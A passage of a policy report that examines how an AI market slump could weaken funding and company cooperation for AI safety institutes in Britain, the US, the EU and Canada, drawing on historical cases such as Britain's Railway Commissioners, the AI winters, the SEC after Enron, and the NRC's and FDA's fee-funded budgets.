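OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered up to £200 million in model credits to a British biosecurity initiative. Credits let researchers use a company's models for free, up to a set value. The offer is larger than the government's new money but much less flexible. Researchers can't pay salaries with credits, or spend OpenAI's credits on testing a Chinese model. The companies set the prices, so £200 million of credits costs them less than £200 million to provide. If either company went bankrupt, its unused credits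 might be worth nothing.

In a funding stall, the companies might well keep providing credits, because they would have idle chips and letting scientists use them would cost little beyond electricity. Early access to unreleased models requires engineers to prepare the models and answer testers' questions, and the companies might have laid off some of those engineers. Testing could also produce a damaging report just before a company needed to raise money. So the companies could keep to the £200 million offer while access to the most important models got worse.

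No Act of Parliament established UK AISI, so ministers could close it without passing a law, just as they renamed it. It has still been more stable than the American centre. Labour kept it after replacing the Conservative government that created it. Britain also sets departmental budgets several years ahead, and the 2025 spending review fixed most day-to-day budgets up to spring 2029.

A spending review is only a plan, so if tax revenue fell, the chancellor could ask departments for savings before 2029. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would then have to weigh the institute's funding against university research. Britain is more exposed to this pressure than the US because its chancellors set themselves borrowing limits and investors punish them for breaking those limits. A statute would not remove that pressure, but it could give the institute a right to see models even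 if companies stopped cooperating voluntarily.

### Bodies in Brussels and Ottawa

Unlike UK AISI, the European AI Office has statutory powers behind its work. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, test the models and require access to them, including their source code. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

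An AI company in financial trouble could not lawfully save money by refusing to cooperate with the EU AI Office, though it could stop selling in Europe. The office also doesn't have to justify its work as a way to win an AI race, because the Commission must enforce the AI Act whether or not AI is booming.

The EU's AI Act protects the AI Office's duties better than its staffing. The office had more than 125 people in 2025, but many of them worked on promoting AI rather than checking it. The Commission could leave the Act in force but assign too few people to enforce it. The EU's current seven-year budget runs to the end of 2027, so a slump now would do most of its damage through the negotiations over the next one. Member states with falling tax revenue would want to pay less. The Act requires the Commission to review by August 2028 whether the office has enough powers and resources, which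 is probably too late to influence those negotiations.

Legislators can also change a law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems after companies complained about the burden. A stall might strengthen such complaints, since a struggling company can plausibly say that compliance leads to job losses.

Canada's smaller AI Safety Institute faces the same pressures. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. A five-year commitment helps with hiring more than CAISSI's yearly vote does, but it will run out around 2029, possibly during a slump. The institute cannot compel companies to hand over their models and is too small to test many of them alone. It relies partly on joint work with larger institutes, so British or American budget cuts could reduce Canadian testing even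 if Canada kept its own funding commitment.

### Which bodies are most exposed

The following ranking is a judgement based on each body's budget rules, legal powers and reasons for existing.

| Route | Most exposed | Second | Third | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tax revenue | UK AISI | Canada's institute | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
| Lost political attention | CAISSI | Canada's institute | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
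| Loss of the race argument | CAISSI | Canada's institute | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
| Loss of free access and credits | UK AISI | CAISSI | Canada's institute | EU AI Office |

UK AISI ranks first in two rows partly because it has more to lose. It has the largest budget of the three bodies without enforcement powers, and much of its reputation rests on testing models before their release. CAISI ranks low on tax revenue because the US government can borrow more freely and cutting CAISI's $10 million would save little. But CAISI has almost no protection if political attention fades, because its funding depends on a yearly vote and it has no law of its own or permanent director.

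Canada's institute ranks second on the race argument because the government funded it as part of a C$2.4 billion package meant mainly to build up the country's AI industry. If that project lost support, the institute could lose its funding too. The positions in the middle of the table are close, and a single law or change of minister could reverse them.

### What the 2027 budgets would show

If Congress gives CAISI another $10 million for 2027, that will be weak evidence of how the slump affects its budget, because the centre received the same amount in three years of boom. A final figure near $28 million would be more informative, because it would suggest that Congress still supported testing despite the sell-off and the House's cuts to NIST. But legislators might be reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, in which case the increase would be poor evidence of what they would do in a year without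 incidents.

The centre would also be safer, even with a modest sum, if Congress changed the wording from "up to" to "no less than". If the administration spent less than Congress allowed, the centre would shrink while its published budget still looked healthy.

Trump's budget request for 2028 is due early in 2027. The Institute for Progress considers the request the executive branch's best tool for shaping later budgets and wants Trump to request $84 million. The Commerce Department drafted its proposal before the worst of the sell-off, but the White House can still revise it, so a request well below $28 million would be the first strong sign that the administration had lost interest.

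In Britain, the sign to watch is whether the £120 million permanently raises the institute's regular budget or ends after a few years. In Brussels, the sign is how many people the Commission assigns to enforcing the rules on general-purpose models once its powers have been in force for a full year. Budgets will not show whether companies are still cooperating, so the institutes would have to publish how many models they examined before release, how long they had with each one, and which developers refused them access.

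## What happened to public oversight after past technology busts

No AI safety institute has yet been through a crash, so the best evidence comes from public bodies that oversaw earlier technologies. Oversight plausibly grows after a bust that exposes wrongdoing and shrinks after one that only disappoints people. Fraud gives legislators someone to punish and a reason to hire inspectors, while disappointment mostly makes them want to save money. The history of the American securities regulator fits this pattern well, but the oversight of Britain's early railways does not.

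### The Railway Commissioners

The British government put very little money into early railways and supported them mainly through legislation. Each company needed its own Act of Parliament, which limited its shareholders' liability (Glynn 1984, *The Development of British Railway Accounting*) and usually let it buy land from owners who did not want to sell. Promoters made 63 applications to Parliament in 1843 and 562 in 1845 (Campbell and Turner 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*). About a quarter of MPs invested in railway shares.

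Railway shares lost 66% of their value between August 1845 and April 1850. Construction spending did not peak until 1847, when it was about three quarters of the size of the national budget, according to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). Shareholders had agreed to pay in instalments as the work went on, so companies could keep building with money from people who probably regretted buying. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line, and companies built roughly half of it. A similar delay today would put the peak of AI investment in 2028, two years after the peak in share prices.

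The Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, had inspected new railway lines since 1840. In August 1846 Parliament moved this work to a separate body, the Commissioners of Railways. Its president was to earn £2,000 a year and two other commissioners £1,500 each (Sainty, 1974, *Committee of the Privy Council for trade and plantations 1786-1870*). By 1847 it had three army engineers as inspectors, up from one. In an 1848 debate, the MP George Bankes complained that the annual cost of supervising railways had risen from about £3,300 to £13,522 (Hansard, *The Railway Commission*).

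The 1846 Act provided the commissioners' salaries but left most of their new duties to a later law. Edward Strutt, their first president, introduced a bill to add those duties in February 1847. Bankes said in another debate recorded in Hansard that it would have let officials enter and mark out private land against the owner's wishes. Landowners and railway promoters fought the bill, the government withdrew it, and the commissioners never got their extra powers. William Gladstone, a future prime minister, told the Commons that Parliament had been wrong to create a body before deciding what it would control.

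The commissioners had so little to do that they were easy to mock. Gladstone read out a long passage from their first report about whether a soldier's surveying instruments counted as luggage. George Hudson, the "railway king" who chaired several companies, said that "one man of common sense could do all the work". When Bankes tried to repeal the 1846 Act, Hudson voted with him, and they narrowly lost, by 62 votes to 73. An MP on the other side remarked on how many railway men sat on the benches opposite.

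Some of this criticism was unfair. A minister told the Lords in June 1848 that the commissioners' engineers had written 22 special reports on accidents and that companies had readily adopted most of their suggestions, according to Hansard. The government cut the commission anyway. It stopped paying a president in 1848 and left another salaried post empty. By August 1850 the commission's yearly grant had fallen to £7,946, according to Hansard, 41% less than the 1848 estimate but still more than double what the Board of Trade used to spend.

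The commission also went from three inspectors to two in 1850. Britain's railways grew from 3,945 miles in 1847 to 6,621 in 1850, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), so each inspector had about two and a half times as much track to cover as in 1847. The cut was less reckless than that ratio suggests, because inspectors spent much of their time approving new lines and fewer of these were opening. But accidents also happened on old lines, and Hansard records that in May 1851 the minister responsible, Henry Labouchere, answered questions in the Commons about two "most disastrous accidents". Less than three months later, Parliament abolished the commissioners.

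The *Railway Regulation Act, 1851*, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, abolished the railway commissioners but gave their powers to the Board of Trade and let it keep their staff. The Board's president and vice-president were already commissioners, so the change probably made little difference to railway companies at first. The third inspector's post returned in 1853, and the government provided for a fourth in 1867. The inspectorate still exists as part of Britain's Office of Rail and Road. However, the 1851 law ended a separate body that might have acquired much wider control over the industry.

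Money had more to do with the commissioners' fall than railway safety did. The government was short of funds, and MPs had just forced it to drop a plan for a higher income tax. The commissioners' missing powers made their salaries hard to defend. Railway companies also hired away their best staff. Lord John Russell, the prime minister, told the Commons that one engineer had left for a company that paid him more than three times as much. Russell wanted a smaller number of well-paid officials, and said that having no supervision would be better than going back to the weak board the commissioners had replaced.

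In early 1849, while these cuts were under way, Hudson's shareholders discovered that he had falsified accounts and taken their money. Glynn puts the alleged frauds at £598,785. A House of Lords committee began to investigate how railways audited their accounts. The chairman of the Great Western Railway told the committee that he would never do business with another railway based only on its published accounts. Several witnesses wanted a uniform format for accounts and independent auditors.

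Parliament rejected railway audit bills in 1848 and 1849. According to Hansard, Labouchere then waited for railway directors to propose their own bill, but admitted in February 1850 that they had failed to agree on one. Hansard also records that an MP raised the subject again a month later, but the sitting ended because fewer than forty members were present. Parliament did not require a standard form of accounts until 1868, nineteen years after Hudson's exposure and soon after another railway mania. The maximum penalty for ignoring the rule was £5 a day, according to the Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868*.

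### The AI winters

Governments have also given up on AI before. Researchers call the busts of the 1970s and 1980s "AI winters", as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes. No AI safety institute existed then, so these episodes show how states drop a technology but not what happens to the people who check it.

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the university work on AI, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field and published his report in 1973. Lighthill approved of programs for practical jobs, such as automating factories, and of computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the research meant to connect the two, especially general-purpose robots. The programs from this research could handle toy problems, but in larger problems the number of possibilities grew so fast that no computer could search them all.

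The council then withdrew support from much of the field. The cuts hit Edinburgh University hard, even though its robot, Freddy, could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. British researchers in the areas that lost support waited ten years for large-scale public funding to return. In 1983, the government committed about £200 million to the Alvey programme for advanced computing, which included some AI.

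Alvey was largely a response to the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's trade ministry had started in 1982. The ministry wanted computers that could reason by applying rules of logic, using many processors at once, and spent more than ¥50 billion over ten years. Its engineers built working machines, but by then ordinary computers had become so cheap and fast that few customers wanted specialised ones. The ministry let the main project end in 1992 and gave away the software. No later sponsor funded logic programming, the project's central method, on that scale.

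The United States also responded to Japan. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA promised the Army a driverless vehicle, the Air Force a computerised assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of its computing office, cut funding for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA soon dropped the driverless vehicle too and moved money to faster computers. Driverless cars did not have another major public success until 2005, when five finished DARPA's race across the Mojave Desert.

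In each country, officials were most willing to pay for work with an obvious use, and the most ambitious research lost its sponsors. Safety institutes do some of both. Checking whether a current model will help a hacker is useful immediately, but the value of studying how to control a much more capable model depends on a forecast that one will be built, which makes it more like the robot research that Lighthill disliked. Funding came back in Britain partly because another country seemed to be getting ahead. This gives some support to people who defend the US testing centre as a way to compete with China, though none of the money justified that way in the 1980s went to checking AI.

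### Securities regulation after Enron and WorldCom

The American government had paid for much of the early internet through defence and science budgets. In the 1990s it encouraged private investment, opening local telephone markets to new competitors in 1996 and temporarily banning new taxes on internet access in 1998. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily and laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed.

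Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq lost 78% of its value. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In June 2002, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which made it look profitable. It filed for bankruptcy in July.

The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on company accounts and share trading, grew by only 5% during the boom, from 2,705 people in 1995 to 2,840 in 2000. The figures in the next table come from the SEC's *Budget History* and a staffing record, the SEC's *Frequently Requested FOIA Document* (2009).

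| Fiscal year | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $423 million | 2,936 |
| 2003 | $716 million | 3,060 |
| 2005 | $913 million | 3,851 |
| 2007 | $882 million | 3,465 |

InvestmentNews' *Administration seeks a nearly 11% budget hike for SEC* links the 2003 jump in the SEC's budget to the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The order of events supports that explanation. In early 2002, after Enron had failed and share prices had been falling for almost two years, President George W. Bush asked for only about $467 million for the SEC for 2003. Later that year, five weeks after WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts, he signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which authorised $776 million for 2003. Congress eventually provided $716 million.

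The act also set up a board to inspect auditors and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audited, as Arthur Andersen had done with Enron. Chief executives had to certify their companies' accounts personally and could go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Congress passed these rules within a year of the first big bankruptcy, while British shareholders had waited nineteen years for a standard balance sheet.

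The SEC could not hire as quickly as its funding grew. In 2003 it committed only $619 million of its $716 million budget and had just 51 more staff than the year before. Many of the new posts were still empty in 2004, according to *SEC Budget Allocation Mandate*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Most of the extra staff arrived in 2004 and 2005, when WorldCom was no longer in the headlines.

The SEC's growth reversed from 2005 to 2007, when its budget fell by 3% and its staff by 10%, just before the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Mary Schapiro, who took over the SEC in 2009, told senators that the losses had hampered enforcement and inspections, according to CU Times' *SEC expects to collect 1 billion in fees* (2010). By 2010 there were 49% more registered investment advisers than in 2003, but the SEC still had fewer staff than in 2005.

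Congress acted so quickly partly because many voters had lost retirement savings and an election was due in November 2002. It could also give the money to an established organisation, the SEC, which was almost seventy years old, had thousands of employees and could already investigate companies and take them to court. By contrast, the Railway Commissioners had been in place for less than two years when Bankes began trying to get rid of them.

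### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, even though there was no technology bust at the time. The OTA, established in 1972, wrote reports on subjects such as nuclear waste, genetic testing and computer security, but had no power to regulate. It had roughly 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, around 1% of what Congress spent on itself.

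Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they started with Congress's own staff. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had annoyed some of them since 1984, when it published a paper doubting President Reagan's plan for space-based missile defence. Its supporters pointed out that one good report could save more than the office cost in a year. But the savings showed up in other agencies' budgets, and no industry or group of voters depended on the OTA enough to fight for it.

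Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, seven weeks after the web browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public, which many people regard as the start of the dot-com boom. Congress therefore had no technology office of its own while the internet industry grew and crashed. Its auditors at the Government Accountability Office began doing some technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, but Congress has not restored the OTA.

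Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the 1972 law that created it. Jay Obernolte's bill would put the US testing centre into law, but Congress could still defund the centre.

A change of majority and a wish to save a trivial amount of money were enough for Congress to close the OTA in a growing economy. This makes it harder to blame a crash for what happens to a small technical body during one. If Congress closed CAISI during a fall in AI shares in 2027, people would probably blame the fall, but Congress might have closed it anyway.

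### Testing the pattern

Only two of these four cases test whether wrongdoing leads to more oversight, since the AI winters had no overseer and the OTA closed without a bust. The SEC's growth supports the idea, especially because its largest budget increase came after WorldCom's admission and not when shares first fell. The railway case mostly contradicts it, because Parliament kept cutting the commissioners and rejected an audit bill in the same year, even though Hudson's frauds were notorious.

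The railway mania did not produce much new oversight, although it was a scandal by the standards of the time. Odlyzko shows that the public blamed Hudson and other dishonest directors for the disaster, but he also makes a strong case that fraud did not cause the losses. The new lines cost more to build than their promoters had forecast and attracted less traffic, and the industry's revenue per mile fell from £3,470 in 1845 to £2,080 in 1850. Hudson's tricks hid the problem for a while. Even if the mania was mainly a disappointment, it still counts against the pattern, because legislators respond to what they and their voters believe.

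A better defence is that MPs had turned against the commissioners in 1848, before anyone exposed Hudson, and that an agency is hard to revive once it has lost its president and its promised powers. Even so, Parliament had more than two years after Hudson's exposure to change its mind before it finally abolished the agency.

A deeper problem is that most busts contain both wrongdoing and disappointment. Odlyzko writes that "every time a bubble collapses, substantial financial abuses are uncovered". If he is right, hardly any bust is purely a disappointment, and a historian can classify each one by what happened to the regulator afterwards, calling it a scandal if new laws followed and a disappointment if they didn't. Avoiding this would require measuring the wrongdoing in dozens of busts without looking at the laws that followed, for example by counting convictions or the value of false profits.

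More cases would probably seem to support the pattern at first. Congress created the SEC in 1934 after hearings into Wall Street's conduct before the 1929 crash, and it passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis. But these examples come to mind because they produced famous laws, and a scandal that led to nothing, like the one over railway audits, is much easier to forget.

Several other differences could explain why the SEC grew and the commissioners did not. A quarter of MPs had invested in railway shares, and Hudson sat in the Commons, whereas Enron's managers had to lobby Congress from outside. Most British men and all British women lacked the vote in the 1840s, so many who lost their savings could not vote against an MP. The SEC also already had legal powers. Two usable cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

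The evidence somewhat better fits the narrower claim that a scandal can strengthen oversight of the particular wrongdoing it exposed. Enron and WorldCom had lied in their accounts, so Congress gave money and powers to the people who check accounts. Hudson had also lied in his accounts. His exposure led to a series of auditing bills, which failed, but it gave MPs no particular reason to hire another engineer to inspect bridges and signals.

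### Which kind of bust an AI stall would be

So far, AI shares seem to have fallen mostly because profits were disappointing, although the scandal at Nvidia complicates this explanation. If the boom actually stalled, more abuses would probably come out. Odlyzko told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025 that AI companies' deals were creating complicated structures "which nobody fully understands until things blow up", and that this was typical of bubbles.

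Exposing financial abuses would do little for the agencies that oversee AI safety. If an AI company were found to have inflated its revenue, Congress might well give the SEC more investigators and tighten the rules on off-balance-sheet debt, but it would have no obvious reason to give CAISSI more people to test whether models can help with biological weapons. The reaction might resemble Ramzanali's programme, which leaves out testing.

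Safety institutes would gain more if the wrongdoing concerned safety, for example if a company had hidden a dangerous test result from the government. A crash could expose such wrongdoing. When Enron collapsed, investigators obtained its employees' emails, and a federal energy regulator later published hundreds of thousands of them. If a major AI developer went bankrupt, its internal messages about safety could become public in a similar way, but no major developer has failed so far.

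OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face became public without a crash. It might lead legislators to support AI testing, as WorldCom's accounting fraud led them to support the SEC, but it could be several years old by the time of a long stall. The SEC's budget suggests that legislators' interest in accounting fraud had faded within three years of Sarbanes-Oxley.

A technical stall would look more like the AI winters. An institute that had justified its budget with forecasts could lose funding, along with the researchers who made those forecasts, unless a safety scandal renewed support for the institute.

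The American and British institutes resemble the Railway Commissioners more than the SEC. Both are young, neither can compel an AI company to hand over a model, and both lose staff to the companies they examine. CAISSI is especially similar because its promised expansion is still waiting for Congress. But the institutes are worse off in one important way. When Parliament abolished the commissioners, it could transfer their legal powers to the Board of Trade. If a government closed CAISSI or UK AISI, another office could inherit the staff and computers, but the companies could refuse to work with it.

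The EU AI Office is closer to the SEC because it already has legal powers. After a scandal, member states could strengthen it just by paying for more inspectors. They would still need to find qualified people. That took the SEC about two years, even though it was hiring accountants and lawyers, who are much more common than people who can test an advanced AI model.

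## What happened to regulators funded by industry fees when the industry shrank

The Railway Commissioners and the SEC both depended on legislators for their budgets. New York's AI office will instead charge the companies it oversees, and supporters of compulsory fees expect this funding to hold up better in a slump. Industry has funded several American regulators for decades, and some of those regulators have been through a bust.

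### How a fee becomes a budget

Suppose 100 companies of equal size fund a regulator that spends $100 million a year, and 20 of them close. If the regulator divides its costs among the remaining companies, each company's fee rises from $1 million to $1.25 million and the regulator's income stays the same. If it charges a fixed rate on sales or assets, the remaining companies' fees stay the same and its income falls to $80 million.

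The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, divides its costs among groups of licence holders. When a company gives up its licence partway through a year, the NRC collects the unpaid fees from the others in its group. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings institutions until 2011, charged each institution according to its size, condition and complexity, so it lost income when a large one failed.

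A regulator that collects fees may still need permission to spend them. Congress votes on the NRC's total budget every year, although companies repay most of it. Congress also sets how much the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may collect and spend in fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2020). The OTS needed no yearly vote, so it was freer from Congress but more dependent on the lenders.

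### The nuclear renaissance that never came

In 2005 Congress offered loan guarantees, tax credits and insurance against regulatory delays to companies that built nuclear reactors. By late 2008 power companies had announced plans for up to 30 reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected 20 applications covering 29 reactors and added 430 posts in fiscal 2007 and 2008, mainly to review them, according to its *Project Aim 2020*.

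The NRC's budget rose from $669 million in 2005 to about $1.1 billion in 2010, and the fees it had to collect rose by 69% to $911 million, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017). Owners of existing plants probably paid for some of this growth, because the NRC puts licensing new reactors in the same fee group as overseeing old ones.

Then natural gas became cheap and most of the projects stopped. Only two of the new reactors, both in Georgia, have produced power, starting in 2023 and 2024. Owners also closed thirteen older reactors between 2013 and 2022, seven of them because they could not compete in their regional electricity markets.

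The next table shows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) staff in full-time equivalents. The figures come from *Project Aim 2020*, a 2015 NRC statement, and the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

| Fiscal year | Staff |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 3,061 |
| 2010 | 3,976 |
| 2015 | 3,677 |
| 2018 | about 3,190 |
| 2025 | 2,921 |
| 2026 | 2,802 |
| 2027 (requested) | 2,606 |

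The first round of cuts was slow. The NRC shed 587 staff, about 15% of the total, between 2011 and 2017, according to GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017). Managers called this "rightsizing". Commissioner Kristine Svinicki disliked the term and said the agency had "prepared and staffed for an amount of work that didn't materialize", according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016). GAO was more worried about which people were leaving. The NRC then had no systematic record of its employees' skills, so it could not be sure what expertise it was losing. It has since built such a record.

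The cuts were slow partly because a regulator's work does not shrink in step with its industry. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, the NRC had to move staff from licence reviews to checking whether American plants could survive something similar, just as plans for new plants were being abandoned. A testing centre could face the same problem if a serious AI accident happened during a stall.

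The NRC had already been through a longer contraction. It hired 146 inspectors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which fits the idea that a scandal strengthens oversight of whatever went wrong. But power companies cancelled about 100 planned plants, and by 1998 the NRC's budget, adjusted for inflation, was the smallest in its history. Its chairman told the Senate that the research budget had fallen by about 80% in 17 years. Research was presumably easier to cut than inspections, because operating plants need inspecting even if no one plans to build more.

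### Who pays for the plants that closed

For years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to recover about 90% of its budget from companies. A law Congress passed at the end of 2018 raised this to about 100%, but it exempts many activities, such as preparing rules for new kinds of reactor. The exemptions came to $152.6 million in 2026, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Companies therefore pay about 84% of the $971.5 million budget, and taxpayers pay the rest.

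The NRC bills companies by the hour for reviews and inspections, then spreads its remaining costs across all of them as annual fees. In 2026 it had to raise $527.6 million in annual fees from 95 reactors, or $5.554 million each. One of the 95 is Palisades in Michigan, which had closed but has since rejoined the group. If the other twelve closed reactors were still paying and the NRC's costs were the same, each bill would be about $4.93 million. The closures have therefore raised each remaining reactor's bill by up to $620,000 a year, though probably by less, since twelve more reactors would have created some extra work for the NRC.

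The hourly charge shows the problem of fixed costs more precisely. The NRC adds up the salaries of the staff who do reviews and inspections, the cost of supporting them and the agency's general overheads, and divides the total by the hours those staff work:

$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 staff × 1,481 hours each) ≈ $337 an hour

The rate was $318 in 2025. Between the two years the number of these staff fell by 7%, but support costs and overheads, which make up more than half of the total, fell by less than 2%. Each remaining hour therefore has to cover a larger share of the cost of buildings, computers and managers.

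Companies told GAO that the bills were high and hard to predict. The NRC finalised its fees late in the year and used the last quarterly bill to correct any error in the earlier ones. In 2015 this raised the final bill for one group of nuclear fuel plants by 72%, from about $1.8 million to $3.1 million.

Congress responded with the *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act*, which aims to fund the NRC "without burdening existing licensees unfairly" for bad forecasts or early closures. The law also caps annual fees for operating reactors (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The cap protects the remaining plants but moves the risk back to the regulator. If enough plants closed that fees for the rest reached the cap, the NRC would have to spend less or persuade Congress to make up the difference.

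### Losing staff while the industry grew

The NRC's fastest recent staff losses have come during a nuclear revival. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). That net loss of 451 is more than three quarters of the number it lost in the six years after 2011.

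The NRC mostly attributes the fall in its technical staff to a federal scheme that paid employees to resign and to other voluntary departures. Lack of money did not cause the fall, since Congress had raised the agency's budget by $27.4 million for 2026 and reactor operators were paying their bills. The Trump administration has since asked for 8.1% less for 2027 because it expects faster reviews to save work, although it also wants many more reactors.

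The administration has also limited some of the fees. Under an executive order of May 2025, the NRC set fixed caps on its charges for certain reviews from August 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which studies policy on new reactors, argued that no law authorises these caps. If a review costs more than its cap, other companies or taxpayers will presumably have to pay the rest.

The NRC's experience suggests that New York's compulsory fee would not stop a hostile governor from leaving posts in the AI office empty. The fee might even make the staffing cuts less visible, because companies would keep paying it and the office would still have a respectable budget.

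### The regulator that needed Washington Mutual

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw thrifts, which take savings and mostly make home loans. The largest was Washington Mutual, with over $300 billion in assets. It paid the OTS at least $30 million a year in fees from 2003 to 2008, or 12–15% of the agency's revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a Senate subcommittee. To replace that money, the OTS would have had to raise every other thrift's fees by 14–18%.

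Lenders also had some choice of regulator. A lender with a national bank charter answered to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another part of the Treasury, and could apply to become a thrift under the OTS. Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, did this in March 2007. Both offices depended on fees from the lenders they regulated, so when a lender switched, its old regulator lost fees and its new one gained them.

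The OTS knew about serious problems at Washington Mutual but, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, took no enforcement action to correct them until the bank was losing billions of dollars. It also resisted attempts by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to examine the bank. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. JPMorgan Chase bought its banking business, which ended the OTS's income from Washington Mutual.

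The Office of Thrift Supervision had been growing before Washington Mutual failed, and its workforce had risen by almost 19% since 2005, to 1,069. In 2008 the agency said that losing Washington Mutual and other west coast thrifts would force it to redeploy examiners. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the agency before it became clear how long it could survive on smaller fees. In July 2011 its duties passed to the Comptroller of the Currency, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve.

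The OTS may have been lenient because its leaders believed in light regulation, rather than because it depended on fees. The office cut its staff by 25% between 2001 and 2004, according to *The Second S&L Scandal*, a highly critical report by the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group. In 2005 its new director, John Reich, warned regulators against interfering with thrifts that had shown they could manage risky loans. The Federal Reserve, which did not depend on lenders' fees, also let dangerous mortgage lending spread.

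The FDIC is a better comparison because banks fund it too. It charges insured banks premiums and has to pay when one fails. A bank could not escape those premiums by switching from one federal charter to another, and the FDIC wanted to examine Washington Mutual more closely. This suggests that industry funding is less dangerous when firms can't take their fees to another regulator and the regulator bears some of the cost of a failure.

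If a firm certified under California's SB 813 relied on one developer for 15% of its income, and that developer could switch to a competing firm, the certified firm would be in much the same position as the OTS.

### Drug companies' fees and Congress's share

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA to help cover the cost of reviewing their products. Congress has renewed the arrangement, usually every five years (Dabrowska and Thaul, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, 2018). The fees are supposed to add to public money, not replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2017). Even so, fee revenue grew by 33% between 2016 and 2020, while the money Congress voted grew by 19%.

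Congress wrote a trigger into the law to keep company fees from replacing money that Congress cuts. If Congress gives the FDA less than a formula requires, the agency loses access to the fees until Congress makes up the shortfall, as BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years* explains. For example, an agency might get $100 million from Congress and $100 million from companies, with a trigger at $90 million. If Congress cut its share to $90 million, the agency would still have $190 million, but at $89 million it would lose access to the fees and have only the $89 million from Congress.

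This trigger is a strong answer to the worry that gifts under the EPIC Act would give Congress an excuse to spend less on AI testing. Legislators have a good reason not to make a small cut if they know it could shut down drug reviews. But if they miscalculate, or want to harm the agency, the trigger makes the damage much worse.

A second rule requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of public money on the work fees support. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026* reports that agency staff feared they could meet this rule under the House's 2026 budget only by cutting work that fees don't fund. In an AI testing centre, a similar rule might protect the tests companies wanted at the expense of research they had not asked for.

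After Congress expanded the FDA's industry fees in 2012, the agency collected the extra money but could not use it, because it had to keep its spending at the old level, according to RAPS's *President Signs into Law Budget Bill*. It was still expected to work towards the new performance goals.

Reviews did become faster. Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the typical time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The evidence on safety is less clear. The same auditors found that about 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. That difference is small given how few drugs are withdrawn.

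In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The same year, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approvals had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

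If Carpenter is right, the danger came more from the deadlines that companies obtained in return for the fees than from the fees themselves. An AI company that paid for testing could similarly ask for results within two weeks. Testers could then miss something even if they reported their findings honestly.

None of this shows what happens when the companies that pay the fees fail, because the drug industry has not had a comparable collapse. The FDA has some protection against such a collapse. Since 2017, about 80% of its prescription drug fees have come from annual charges on drugs already approved, which are steadier than charges on new applications. It also keeps a reserve, which helped it continue reviews during the government shutdown in autumn 2025, when it could not accept new applications that required a fee.

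The FDA's current user fee arrangement expires in September 2027, and the government must send Congress the proposed new agreements by 15 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Gibson Dunn's *FDA's User Fee Programs at a Crossroads* reports that some people close to the Trump administration, including the adviser Calley Means, want to end industry funding altogether. The fees could therefore lapse if Congress turned against them, even if companies were willing to keep paying.

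### The consumer bureau and the central bank's losses

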